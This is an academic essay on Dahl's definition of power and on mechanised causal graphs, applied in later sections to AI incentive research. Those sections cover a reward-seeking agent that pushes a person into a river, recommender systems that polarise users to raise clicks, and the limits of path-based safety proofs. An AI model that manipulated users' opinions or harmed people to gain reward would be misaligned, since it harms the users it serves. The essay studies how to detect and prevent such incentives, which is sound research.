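The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Dahl's power and republican freedom* (2008), writes that Dahl's analysis needs "a few more or less minor corrections". He also wants to extend it to cover power that A exercises other than by a single act at a particular moment. The notorious teacher's effect on Jones when she says nothing may be an example.

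### What Dahl meant to cover

Much of the later argument about Dahl's definition grew out of his 1961 book *Who Governs?*, a study of who influenced decisions in the city of New Haven. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision. The sociologist Steven Lukes added that they can shape what other people want. Dahl's view became known as the first "face" of power, and these two additions as the second and third.

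In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin argues that the critics confused Dahl's 1957 definition with the measures he used in New Haven. By his account, Lukes conceded in 2015 that the definition covers all three faces of power, but replied that such a broad concept could not have guided the New Haven research. Lukes also thought the definition was too broad because it included accidental influence, and that Dahl kept revising it because he was dissatisfied with it. Baldwin answers that "getting" someone to do something already implies a purpose. He finds only one important revision, in 1976, when Dahl made A's preferences part of the definition. This made it easier to deal with people who anticipate what A wants and act on it unprompted.

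Baldwin's point about "getting" is a fair reading of the sentence, but the formula supports Lukes. Dahl writes in the same article that M is independent of A's intent, and the father who causes his son to go swimming doesn't intend to. If a man's cough leads a stranger to change seats on a train, M can be as high as it is for a threat.

This dispute is mostly about A, though Lukes did place a condition on B in 1974, when he held that power always works against B's interests. Baldwin reports that Lukes gave this up in 2005, citing seat belts, teaching and parenting. The condition concerned what is good for B, not whether B has a choice. If the 1957 definition covers shaping other people's wants, it includes cases in which B complies gladly because A taught him what to like.

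### Does B have to comply by choice?

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, require much more of B than Dahl does. They say a power relation exists when A and B are in conflict and B complies because he fears losing something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. B must therefore understand the demand, regard the penalty as a loss, and believe that A will impose it. For example, a sentry who shouts an order at a deaf man has no power over him at that moment, because the man can't hear the demand.

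Suppose a sentry points his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. If the man is a soldier who obeys sentries on principle, the gun is irrelevant, and Bachrach and Baratz call this authority rather than power. Dahl's measure M is still high if the soldier would have walked on without the order. If a saboteur rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force but failed to exercise power. A third man wants to die and ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot him. This man has power over the sentry, because the sentry faces dishonour and prison if he doesn't fire.

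On this view, power differs from force in who decides what B does. A robber who gets a wallet by threatening its owner has exercised power, because the owner could have refused, while a robber who kills the owner to get it has used force. Bachrach and Baratz write that a person under power "retains this choice" of whether to comply, and they cite Thomas Hobbes for the claim that fear doesn't remove the choice. Hobbes wrote that a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does so willingly and could refuse.

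The best argument for their distinction is that threats and force succeed under different conditions. A threat works through B's beliefs and values, so A can fail by misjudging them, whereas a bullet works whatever B thinks. Force can also destroy the power A had through threats. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of the Nazis, who killed civilian hostages to subdue occupied countries, but resistance stiffened. If we use one word for both, we may wrongly expect more force to bring more obedience.

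In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1982) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He distinguishes violence, which acts on bodies and things, from power, which acts on what people do or might do. "Power is exercised only over free subjects," he writes, meaning people who have several ways of behaving open to them. Slavery is therefore not a power relation when the slave is in chains. Foucault adds that if nobody could resist, power would be no different from physical determination. His argument gives a reason, which Dahl's stipulation does not, for treating power over people as a separate subject from control over lamps.

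Others count force as a kind of power or as its extreme. Bachrach and Baratz quote the sociologist Robert Bierstedt, who called force "manifest power" and described it as reducing or eliminating someone's alternatives. They also borrow a definition from Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan that covered both actual and threatened deprivations, but strike out the word "actual". The best argument for counting force as power is that removing alternatives is a matter of degree. Suppose a guard wants to keep a prisoner in a room with ten doors. He locks nine and threatens to shoot if the prisoner uses the tenth. Locking the tenth door would make his control more secure, and it would be odd if that ended his power over the prisoner.

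Bachrach and Baratz can reply that the guard now controls where the prisoner is, but no longer influences any decision the prisoner makes about leaving. They accept that a relation can change like this within minutes. For example, they say that force has turned into power when A pauses while beating B to let him comply, and B gives in for fear of more blows.

Their treatment of manipulation is harder to defend. They class it with force because the victim doesn't know about the demand and so can't choose whether to comply. But a teacher could falsely tell Jones that the book will be on the exam, and Jones could then compare reading it with not reading it and decide to read it. He can't decide whether to obey a demand he doesn't know about, but he still makes a choice, unlike the saboteur hit by a bullet.

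Part of the dispute over force depends on what we take B's response, x, to be. Dahl supposes that the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit, but he doesn't say how. Suppose 10% of students would leave on time anyway, and the police begin, without warning, to tow every car still there at the limit. If x is "the car is gone", M is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If x is "the student drives away in time", M is zero on the first day, because the tow truck arrives only after the student has failed to leave. M may rise later, once students know about the towing and fear it.

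Whether B has a choice depends on the response in question, so one person can control some of B's responses by force and others through power. The owner of the man in chains controls where he is by force, but the man can still refuse to answer a question, so the owner may need a threat to make him speak.

If we take the word "do" in Dahl's definition seriously, the definition excludes most uses of force, because a person who is carried out of a room doesn't do anything. But it doesn't require the person to make a choice. A man who jumps when A slams a door does something he would not otherwise have done, without choosing to.

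## What separates a person who yields to a threat from a device that reacts the same way?

Dahl's formula gives the same result, 0.98, for the teacher who threatens Jones and for someone who presses a light switch. A mechanised graph can distinguish the two cases because it shows how each response would change if its consequences changed. Drawing one for Jones requires knowing how much he dislikes reading and failing. Dahl doesn't say how much, so the payoffs below are only illustrative.

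### Jones as a decision-maker

The teacher (A) decides whether to threaten Jones (D_A). Jones (B) hears the threat, or hears nothing, and then reads the book or doesn't (D_B). Whether he fails the course (F) depends on both. If the teacher has threatened him and he hasn't read the book, she fails him with probability q. Otherwise he passes.

Reading lowers Jones's utility by 1 and failing lowers it by 10, so U_B has arrows from D_B and F. The teacher cares only whether he reads, so U_A has an arrow only from D_B. One time in a hundred, Jones does the opposite of what he chose, perhaps because he loses the book or reads it out of boredom. We can count these slips as part of D_B.

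If the teacher threatens him and he chooses to read, his expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10q = 0.99 + 0.1q. If he chooses not to read, it is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10q = 0.01 + 9.9q. The second loss exceeds the first by 0.98(10q − 1), so he should read if q is above 0.1 and ignore the threat if q is below it.

At q = 0.9, reading has an expected cost of 1.08 and not reading has an expected cost of 8.92, so Jones reads when threatened. Without a threat, he has no reason to. He reads with probability 0.99 if threatened and 0.01 if not, as in Dahl's example, so M is 0.98. At q = 0.05, the expected cost is 0.995 for reading and 0.505 for not reading, so Jones ignores the threat and M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.

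Jones gives in if q times his loss from failing is greater than his loss from reading. If his loss from failing were only 0.5, he would ignore the threat even if the teacher always carried it out.

A teacher who knows that her threats don't work may stop making them, leaving no record of how Jones responds. To find M at q = 0.05, we may have to set D_A ourselves, as in the corrected measure M′.

### A device with the same M

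A device could replace Jones, scanning the book 99 times in 100 when it detects a threat and once in 100 when it doesn't. The table compares Jones with the device after several mechanism interventions, all of which Jones knows about.

| Chance that the teacher carries out the threat (q) | Cost of failing | M for Jones | M for the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
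| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 |

In the first row, Jones's rule and the device's rule are the same function of the threat. The graph has the same equations with either rule, so no observation or object-level intervention can distinguish Jones from the device. For instance, if the school secretly cancelled the penalty on one occasion, Jones would still read and the device would still scan. M at a single setting is therefore not enough to tell them apart, but we can do so by comparing M across mechanism changes.

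The comparison also tells us something about what Jones wants. Jørgensen and colleagues note that behaviour doesn't generally identify the reward behind it, a familiar problem for programs that try to infer people's goals from their actions. Jones's compliance at q = 0.9 tells us only that he minds failing more than about 1.11 times as much as reading. If we lower q and he stops complying at 0.1, we learn that he minds failing ten times as much as reading.

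The device's rule is a best response to Jones's utility when q is above 0.1 but not when it is below, so the device is not an agent relative to that utility. Its rule never changes, like the stone's, so the device can't be a non-trivial agent relative to any other utility either.

A few changes may not be enough to distinguish a better-designed device from a person. Suppose an engineer connects the device to the school's records, so that it stops responding when teachers carry out fewer than one threat in ten. As long as the penalty for failing stays at 10, the device's M will match Jones's at every q.

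We could separate Jones from the device by having the teacher fail threatened students with probability 0.9 whether or not they read. Reading no longer helps Jones, so he stops, and M falls to 0. The device keeps scanning because the records still show teachers carrying out their threats. An engineer could adjust the device for this change and every other one. It would then respond to consequences exactly as Jones does, and the agent test would classify its response as a decision.

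### Which rules Jones responds to

The calculations above give two arrows into Jones's rule, D̃_B, one from F̃, the mechanism that contains q, and one from Ũ_B, which contains the costs. We can check both by s-reachability. When D_B and the threat are known, a new parent of either F or U_B can still carry information about U_B.

Only the arrow from Ũ_B is terminal. If failing no longer affected Jones's utility, he would stop responding to q, so he responds to F̃ only because failing lowers his utility. The test therefore classifies D_B as a decision, U_B as a utility and F as a chance variable. By contrast, the device's rule has no incoming arrows.

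There is no arrow from the teacher's rule, D̃_A, even though the teacher makes the threat, because Jones hears what she does. Once he knows that she has threatened him, it makes no difference how often she threatens people. In the graph, a new parent of D_A could reach U_B only through D_A, and knowing D_A blocks that path.

If Jones couldn't hear the teacher, he would have to estimate the probability that she had threatened him. At q = 0.9 he would read if that probability were above 1/9, so his rule would depend on hers. The arrow would also appear if she decided later whether to carry out the threat. F would then depend partly on that second decision, and Jones would respond to her rule for making it.

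Whether the arrow is missing also depends on what we mean by a best response. If the teacher never threatens anyone, all of Jones's plans for responding to a threat have the same expected utility, even a plan to ignore a threat that she would almost certainly carry out. That plan becomes a mistake if she starts making threats. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of relevance. D̃_A is relevant to D̃_B if agents need only play best responses overall, but not if they must choose well in every situation they might face, however unlikely.

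Kenton and colleagues' second assumption is stricter, so it removes the arrow. But a student who has never been threatened may not have thought about what he would do.

The teacher's rule has arrows from Ũ_A and D̃_B, because her threats are useful only if she wants Jones to read and he responds to them. It has no arrow from F̃, because a fall in q changes her behaviour only by changing Jones's.

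### Base and means in the graph

The base of the teacher's power and her means both seem to have places in the graph. The base, her right to fail Jones, belongs to F̃, which determines what can happen to a student who ignores a threat. The means is the action D_A. Dahl describes the base as "inert, passive" until someone exploits it, and in the graph, too, q has no effect on Jones unless the teacher makes a threat.

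Taking away the means is therefore a different intervention from taking away the base. If a sore throat keeps the teacher from speaking to Jones, she loses the means, which is an object-level intervention on D_A. Jones doesn't read this time, but he would still give in to a threat tomorrow. If the school abolishes her right to fail students and announces it, she loses the base, which is a mechanism intervention on F̃. She can still make the threat, but Jones will ignore it.

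If the school secretly abolishes the right, M stays at 0.98 until Jones finds out. His behaviour depends on the base he believes exists, so a bluff can work as well as a real threat. Dahl's definition of the base as A's resources doesn't quite capture this, although he could count Jones's false belief as one of those resources.

The mapping works well for threats and promises, but less well for some of Dahl's other examples. He includes charm and charisma among the possible bases of a president's power over a senator. If the senator complies because he enjoys pleasing the president, we can represent charm in the senator's utility. But if the charm only makes him less careful, it seems to belong in his decision rule.

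### A shove

Suppose the teacher wants Jones to leave the room. D_B now stands for whether he walks out, and we add a variable L for whether he is outside, with arrows from D_A and D_B. The teacher can threaten to fail him if he stays, or she can shove him through the door. The threat has the same payoffs as before, with leaving in place of reading. A shove puts him outside 99 times in 100, and if she does nothing he is outside once in 100.

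| Teacher's action | M for "Jones is outside" | M for "Jones walks out" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, q = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Threat, q = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Shove, any q | 0.98 | 0 |

The shove sets Jones's position, bypassing his decision rule. Changing how bad failing would be for him doesn't alter the shove's effect, just as it doesn't alter what the device does. Jones still passes the agent test while being shoved, because he would respond to a threat, but the teacher can also move him as she would move a chair. We therefore can't infer from his passing the test how someone has influenced him on a particular occasion.

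We can distinguish the threat from the shove by holding D_B fixed, so that Jones stays put whatever he hears. The threat then no longer gets him outside, but the shove still does. Some real shoves are intermediate cases. If Jones sees the teacher coming and can hold on to the door frame, the result depends partly on how much he wants to stay.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can influence a person only by shoving them. The agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but someone is standing in the way on the short route. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route.

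Farquhar and colleagues prevent this by calculating the agent's reward as if the person's position stayed the same whatever the agent did. The agent then gains nothing by barging, so it takes the long route. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent will still take the clear path. It responds to the person's position but has no reason to change it.

The model in this example gives the person a position but no decision rule. The agent can't ask them to step aside, because the model has no variable for what they would do if asked. This may not matter when the aim is to stop an agent from knocking people into rivers, but it is a problem when people's reactions are the main concern.

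### A user with no decision rule

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that selects posts for a user and gets a reward for each click. The posts may change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The designers don't want the system to make the user's clicks more predictable by showing polarising posts.

By Everitt and colleagues' definition, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if its choice of posts would still matter to its reward when the posts could affect that reward only through those opinions. For diagrams with a single decision, they prove the path criterion that Christiano questioned in the actor-critic example. Here the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks, so the system may have a reason to change the user's opinions.

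The proposed solution is to reward the system instead for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the diagram no longer has a path from those opinions to the reward, so it shows no incentive to change them.

Kenton and colleagues argue that this conclusion depends on where the model comes from. Designers usually fit such models to records of past users, which creates the arrow described earlier from the mechanism for the user's changed opinions to the mechanism for the reward. Another arrow leads from the reward mechanism to the system's decision rule, which therefore depends on how people react to posts.

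A numerical example, not from either paper, shows how this could happen. Suppose people click on ordinary posts with probability 0.5 and on angry posts with probability 0.3. A run of angry posts makes a fraction s of people angry, and those people then click on angry posts with probability 0.9. Records of people who saw such a run will show a click rate on angry posts of 0.3(1 − s) + 0.9s = 0.3 + 0.6s.

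A model fitted to these records predicts more clicks for angry posts than for ordinary ones whenever s is above 1/3. For angry posts, it predicts a click rate of 0.6 at s = 0.5, so the system shows them, but only 0.42 at s = 0.2, so the system shows ordinary posts instead. The system's policy depends on how easily posts make people angry, although the current user's anger has no effect on its reward.

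Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They write that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts, and they suggest training it to predict clicks on posts that people see individually. In the example, such a model would predict 0.3 for angry posts whatever the value of s, so the system would always show ordinary posts. Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had such a model in mind, but they object that the same diagram describes both systems, so the diagram alone can't establish that a system is safe.

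The theorem about paths still holds despite this objection. By the formal definition, the system has no incentive to change the current user's opinions, because changing them would gain it nothing. But it may still behave as if it had one. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy. Predicted clicks are such a proxy when the model has learned from people whose opinions had already changed.

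### How far to trust incentive diagrams

Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust this kind of analysis only if every mechanism with an incoming arrow is a decision rule. They think this assumption is often reasonable, and they leave open whether mechanised graphs could extend the analysis to other cases.

The restriction matters because other researchers rely on the path criterion. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies it to media recommendation and takes a missing path to show the "categorical absence" of a goal to influence the variable. With a fitted user model, the path is missing at every value of s, including values where the system shows angry posts because they make people angry.

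The more recent *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards an action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. It uses the criterion to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does. But an overseer who thinks ahead would approve of different actions if the actions' later results changed. The mechanism for approval would then have an incoming arrow from the mechanisms for later states, and the agent's policy would depend on them indirectly. The diagram wouldn't show this dependence, though the designers may want it because it lets the overseer's foresight guide the agent.

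Removing an incentive also doesn't remove side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever they see. The method reduced the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat. They therefore say the method makes a system safe only if the user's preferences are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm.

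### A user who knows what the system wants

In all these diagrams, the user's reactions are ordinary variables. Yet people click differently when they learn what an algorithm tracks, as the music-player experiment showed. We can redraw the user as a decision-maker who knows that the system will use her past clicks to get more clicks from her.

Suppose clicking on an angry post is worth 1 to her, but she would lose 4 if the system then filled her feed with similar posts. If it does this with probability r after a click, she should click only if 4r is less than 1, so she clicks at r = 0.1 and holds back at r = 0.5. Her click is now a decision based on the same kind of calculation that Jones made about the threat, with r in place of q.

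Her rule has an incoming arrow from the system's rule for choosing later posts. Knowing the system's aim helps her predict that rule, but if she knows the rule, the aim makes no further difference. The system's best rule also depends on hers, because what it can infer from a click depends on when she is willing to click. The two rules form a cycle, like those of the worker and the firm.

The designers therefore can't tell from a low click rate on angry posts whether she dislikes them or likes them but doesn't want more. If the designers announce that her clicks will no longer affect her feed, r falls to zero and she starts clicking. A model fitted to her earlier clicks will then underestimate how often she clicks on angry posts.

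The path criterion no longer applies either, because this diagram, like the one of the actor and the critic, has more than one agent.

Some of her reactions may still belong in the graph as ordinary variables. She can decide not to click on an angry post, but she may not be able to decide whether it makes her angry. The system can therefore influence her in two ways, by changing the consequences of her clicks or by changing her mood.

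## Can one person have power over another without doing anything?

The teacher who threatens Jones and the policeman who orders drivers to turn both do something. Philip Pettit, who wants to extend Dahl's analysis beyond single acts, describes a case in which A watches B and would interfere only if B displeased A. If B knows this and takes care not to displease A, A never has to interfere. A seems to have power over B, yet we may be unable to point to anything A did.

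Dahl's definition doesn't fit this case because it requires A to act before B responds. A would interfere after B chooses, or not at all if B is careful.

### Anticipated reactions

Political scientists knew of such cases long before Pettit. In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), Carl Friedrich wrote that most influence changes people's conduct "without any outward appearance of change", because they anticipate how someone else would react. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions and returned to it in a chapter of *Man and His Government*.

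Friedrich's main example is the British Foreign Office. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, said in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replies that the officials considered almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to their next move. They usually guessed correctly, so they rarely had to reverse a policy.

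Before the First World War, the Foreign Office hesitated to say whether Britain would fight. According to Friedrich, Lord Grey believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to join France and Russia against Germany. The cabinet made no such announcement, so the public never reacted to one.

Friedrich's rule is partly advice about evidence. He says that if we see someone reverse a decision because of a person or group, that person or group probably has influence throughout the context. Crowe's single reversal would then suggest wide influence, though Crowe took it to show how little there was.

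### A landlord and a tenant

Suppose a tenant (B) would like to put a political poster in his window. Let x stand for leaving the window bare and y for putting up the poster, which is worth 1 to him. If his landlord (A) sees a poster, the landlord raises the rent with probability r, and the increase costs the tenant 5. If the window is bare, the landlord does nothing.

The poster is worth 1 − 5r to the tenant on average, so he leaves the window bare if r is above 0.2. At r = 0.9, putting up the poster would leave him 3.5 worse off on average, so he doesn't, and the landlord never raises the rent.

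Dahl's M compares two probabilities of a bare window, one given that the landlord raises the rent and one given that he doesn't. He never raises it, so the first probability is undefined. We can give it a value by supposing that a poster is put up by mistake one time in a hundred, perhaps by a guest. Rent rises only follow posters, so the probability of a bare window is 0 given a rent rise and 0.99/0.991, or about 0.999, given none.

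M is therefore about −0.999, as if rent rises nearly always led tenants to put up posters. Dahl's condition about timing rightly rules out this figure but provides no replacement. The corrected measure M′ is 0, because nothing the landlord does after the tenant has chosen can affect the choice.

One might object that watching is itself an act that comes before the choice. The objection holds if the tenant can tell when the landlord is watching. If the tenant puts up the poster whenever the landlord is away, M for the landlord's presence is 1 and Dahl's definition works as it stands. But if the tenant can't tell, he makes the same choice whether or not the landlord is watching that day, so M for watching is 0.

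The landlord also doesn't need to watch closely. If he notices a fraction v of posters and raises the rent for nine in ten of those, the tenant will leave the window bare as long as 0.9v is above 0.2, so noticing one poster in four is enough.

### From acts to rules

Two ways of intervening on the landlord affect the tenant differently. Suppose a friend persuades the landlord to overlook any poster this month, and the tenant doesn't know. This is an object-level intervention, made after the tenant has settled on his rule, and it doesn't change his choice. Now suppose instead that the landlord decides never to raise the rent over a poster, and the tenant learns of it. This is a mechanism intervention, and it leads the tenant to put up the poster, so the probability of a bare window falls from 1 to 0.

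This suggests a second measure, which has rules where Dahl has acts:

M on rules = P(B does x | do(A's rule is ρ)) − P(B does x | do(A's rule is ρ₀)).

Here ρ is A's actual rule and ρ₀ is the rule we compare it with. B knows A's rule in both cases and can adapt to it. If ρ is "raise the rent for nine posters in ten" and ρ₀ is "never raise the rent over a poster", M on rules is 1 − 0 = 1.

Dahl's further conditions have counterparts here. A's rule must be in place before B chooses, although A doesn't have to act by then. The connection between A and B is whatever lets B learn about A's rule.

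The result depends on ρ₀. If we compare our landlord with one who raises the rent for half of all posters, our landlord makes no difference, because the tenant would give in to either. "Never" seems the right choice of ρ₀ if we want to know what the tenant would do when left alone.

M on rules also shows why counting A's acts can mislead. Suppose 1,000 tenants value a poster at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 5. A tenant leaves the window bare if the poster is worth less to him than 5r, so a fraction r of the tenants leave their windows bare.

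| r | Bare windows | Posters | Expected rent rises | M on rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 | 90 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A landlord who deters nine tenants in ten raises the rent as often as one who deters one in ten, and a landlord who deters everybody never raises it, just like one who doesn't care about posters. Crowe was therefore wrong to infer weak influence from a single reversal. But we can't use Friedrich's rule to measure how strong the influence is either, and it gives no evidence at all if everyone anticipates perfectly.

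### Why A's rule now has an arrow into B's

In the earlier example, the teacher's rule for making threats had no arrow into Jones's rule, because he heard what she did before he chose. But the landlord acts after the tenant, so the tenant's choice D_B has an arrow into the landlord's act D_A. Both D_B and D_A have arrows into the tenant's utility U_B.

We can check for a mechanism edge by s-reachability, treating D_B as known. We add a new parent to D_A to represent a change in the landlord's rule. This parent is connected to U_B through D_A, and the path is open because the tenant observes nothing before choosing and so doesn't yet know what the landlord will do. D_A is therefore s-reachable from D_B, and the graph has the edge D̃_A → D̃_B.

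M on rules doesn't replace this check. If the teacher changes her rule from always threatening Jones to never threatening him, he hears no threat and doesn't read the book. M on rules is then 0.98, the same as M on the threat itself.

| | Teacher whose threat Jones has heard | Landlord at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| M′ on acts | 0.98 | 0 |
| M on rules | 0.98 | 1 |
| Arrow from A's rule to B's rule | No | Yes |

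The teacher's rule affects what Jones does by changing what he hears, but leaves his plan for responding to a threat the same. The landlord's rule affects the plan itself, and only the landlord can have this effect without acting.

### Predicting a response that never comes

It may seem strange that the tenant's choice depends on something the landlord doesn't do. Decision theorists have studied a similar dependence in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about someone whose choice another party has predicted. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this dependence with mechanism nodes.

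In one version, you face two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box when you saw it full. Otherwise it is empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from your decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction. They draw no arrow from your actual choice to the prediction, because the predictor made the prediction before you chose.

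The tenant is like the predictor, and the landlord is like the person facing the boxes. The tenant predicts what the landlord would do on seeing a poster. In both cases, the prediction can prevent the situation it is about. If the predictor expects you to take both boxes, you will never see the second one full. Likewise, the landlord will never see a poster if the tenant expects a rent rise.

MacDermott and colleagues recommend always making accurate predictions depend on a rule instead of an act, because otherwise the problem may be inconsistent. For example, suppose the landlord always raises the rent after a poster and never otherwise, and the tenant leaves the window bare if and only if a rent rise is coming. Then neither outcome is possible. If a rise is coming, the tenant leaves the window bare, so the landlord doesn't raise the rent. If no rise is coming, the tenant puts up the poster,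 so the landlord raises the rent.

The contradiction disappears if the tenant responds to the landlord's rule, "raise the rent after a poster". The tenant puts no poster in the window, and the landlord still has the rule although he never needs to apply it. The graph has no cycle between acts, because the arrow into the tenant's side comes from the landlord's rule, D̃_A, and not from his act, D_A.

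The two arrows have different origins. MacDermott and colleagues assume a predictor who is usually right and give the predictor no utility in their graph. The arrow from the landlord's rule to the tenant's exists because the tenant is trying to avoid a rent rise.

Hammond and colleagues note that games in which each side's best rule depends on the other's can have several stable pairs of rules. Once a poster is up, the landlord may have no reason to carry out a penalty that causes him trouble. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty for someone who sees that the second box is full and is tempted to take both. A person who always gives in can expect $11,000 on average, while one who could commit in advance to taking only the full box could expect $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory "updateless" if it chooses the whole rule without considering what the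 agent has since observed. If the landlord gains more from bare windows than he loses by raising the rent, an updateless landlord would raise it even when he would rather not.

### What B has to know

Unlike Dahl's M, M on rules requires B to know something about A, because the landlord's rule can affect the tenant's choice only through what the tenant believes about it. When those beliefs are false, the two measures can differ.

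| Landlord's actual rule | Rule the tenant believes in | Tenant's choice | Rent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine posters in ten | Nine in ten | Bare window | Never |
| Nine posters in ten | Never | Poster | Nine times in ten |
| Never | Never | Poster | Never |
| Never | Nine in ten | Bare window | Never |

In the second row, a false belief destroys the landlord's power, so he often raises the rent. In the fourth, a false belief creates the appearance of power, and an observer who sees a bare window and no rent rise can't tell this row from the first.

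It is hard to say who has power in the fourth row. The landlord's actual rule is "never", so M on rules is 0 for him. If a neighbour spread a false rumour about the landlord, that act came before the tenant's choice and changed it, so Dahl's original M is 1 for the neighbour. If the landlord started the rumour himself, he has ordinary power, by bluffing. But if the tenant simply misread the landlord's expression, the landlord has no power over him.

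Being unsure can have a similar effect to being wrong. Suppose the tenant thinks his landlord is equally likely to raise the rent for nine posters in ten or for none. He asks a friend, who identifies the landlord's rule correctly with probability 0.75. If the friend says the landlord never raises the rent, there is still a 25% chance that he raises it for nine posters in ten. The expected cost of a poster is then 0.25 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.125, which is more than the poster is worth. The tenant therefore leaves the window bare whatever the friend says.

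If we told this tenant the truth, M on rules would be 1. If he has only his friend to rely on, changing the landlord's rule changes nothing. If the friend were right 99% of the time, the tenant would follow the friend's advice, and the difference would be 0.98. So we need to say whether B learns of the change for certain, as the definition assumes, or only as reliably as he would in practice.

The usual distinction between interventions that every agent can adapt to and those that none can is too coarse for this. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each agent respond to the interventions it can see. We could then compute what happens if the landlord changes his rule with the tenant's knowledge and what happens if he changes it without.

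Modelling false beliefs requires a further change, because ordinary multi-agent influence diagrams assume that the agents have correct beliefs about the world and each other's beliefs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) drops this assumption, so an agent can be wrong about the game or about what another agent believes. The landlord can also be mistaken, for example by thinking the tenant knows his rule. He may then take a poster for defiance when the tenant had no idea it would annoy him.

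### Earlier acts and A's preferences

Defenders of Dahl's original formula could reply that the tenant must have learned the landlord's rule, probably from something the landlord did. Perhaps the landlord raised another tenant's rent last year after seeing a poster. That act came before the tenant's choice, and M for it may be high. The same reply would apply to the Foreign Office, if the Venezuela dispute taught its officials what the public would not accept.

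This reply covers many real cases, but not all. The tenant might instead read in his lease that the landlord may raise the rent over a poster, and hear from a mutual friend that the landlord would. Even when the landlord has acted before, the act matters only as evidence of his rule. If the tenant learned that the landlord had since changed his mind, last year's rent rise would no longer deter him.

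Another approach includes A's preferences, as Dahl did in his 1976 revision. In a mechanised graph, we could represent this by changing Ũ_A and letting both rules adjust. In the example, the landlord raises the rent because he dislikes posters. If he stops disliking them, his rule becomes "never raise the rent", and the tenant puts up a poster. This gives the same answer as M on rules.

The answers differ if A's rule doesn't come from A's preferences. Suppose a clerk raises the rent when a tenant puts up a poster, but only because company regulations require it. Changing the clerk's rule affects the tenant, but changing the clerk's opinion of posters doesn't. M on rules therefore assigns the clerk as much power as the landlord. It would assign the same power to an electric fence that shocks nine climbers in ten, since people who know about the fence don't climb it. Including A's preferences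 excludes the fence and assigns the clerk's power to whoever wrote the regulations, but it requires knowing what A wants as well as what A would do.

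## Does the test still find both parties when one controls the other?

The agent test identifies utilities as well as decisions, but Theorem 1 guarantees correct results only under five assumptions. The first often fails when one person controls or cares about another. The test may then miss the person in control or count the two people as one agent, so it may not show what A wants.

### What the first assumption requires

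Under the first assumption, if we link each decision to those of the same agent's utilities that it affects, we get one connected group for each agent. The assumption fails if one agent's choices fall into separate groups. For example, a woman might choose her investments for the money and her holidays for the sunshine, with neither choice affecting the other's result. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases because no experiment could show whether one person or two made the choices. The assumption also fails if an agent's action affects only someone else's utility, or if two agents share a utility.

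The teacher who threatens Jones satisfies the assumption. Her threat affects whether he reads, which is what she cares about, and his reading affects his own utility. If she stopped wanting him to read, she would stop threatening him, so the test finds her decision as well as his.

### A landlord who disappears

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the test misses one of two agents. The first agent's choice, A, affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice, B, affects both utilities. As long as the second agent's rule stays the same, the first agent cannot change its own utility. All its rules are therefore equally good, and if it settles ties in a fixed way, it never switches between them. As a result, the test finds the second agent but labels A and the first agent's utility as chance variables.

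The landlord who watches for posters is in the same position if the extra rent goes to a charity he doesn't care about, so that he neither gains nor loses by raising it. The tenant's choice of window affects them both, but the landlord's response affects only the tenant. The graph still has an arrow from the landlord's rule to the tenant's, which shows what the tenant is adapting to, but the landlord appears only as part of the tenant's surroundings, like an electric fence. The teacher avoids this because she acts before Jones does, and her act can affect what he does.

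An experimenter could get the test to detect the landlord again by paying or fining him for each rent rise. Raising the rent would then affect his own utility, and he would adapt. This would show that he is an agent, but not that he punishes tenants for posters to keep the windows bare.

Political scientists disagree about similar cases. Keith Dowding argues that some groups get what they want without acting, because of how society is structured, and he calls this "systematic luck". One of his examples is capitalists, who benefit because elections and short time horizons stop governments from moving towards socialism. He would call them powerful only if they could respond when someone challenged their interests. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, whether or not they have any political purpose.

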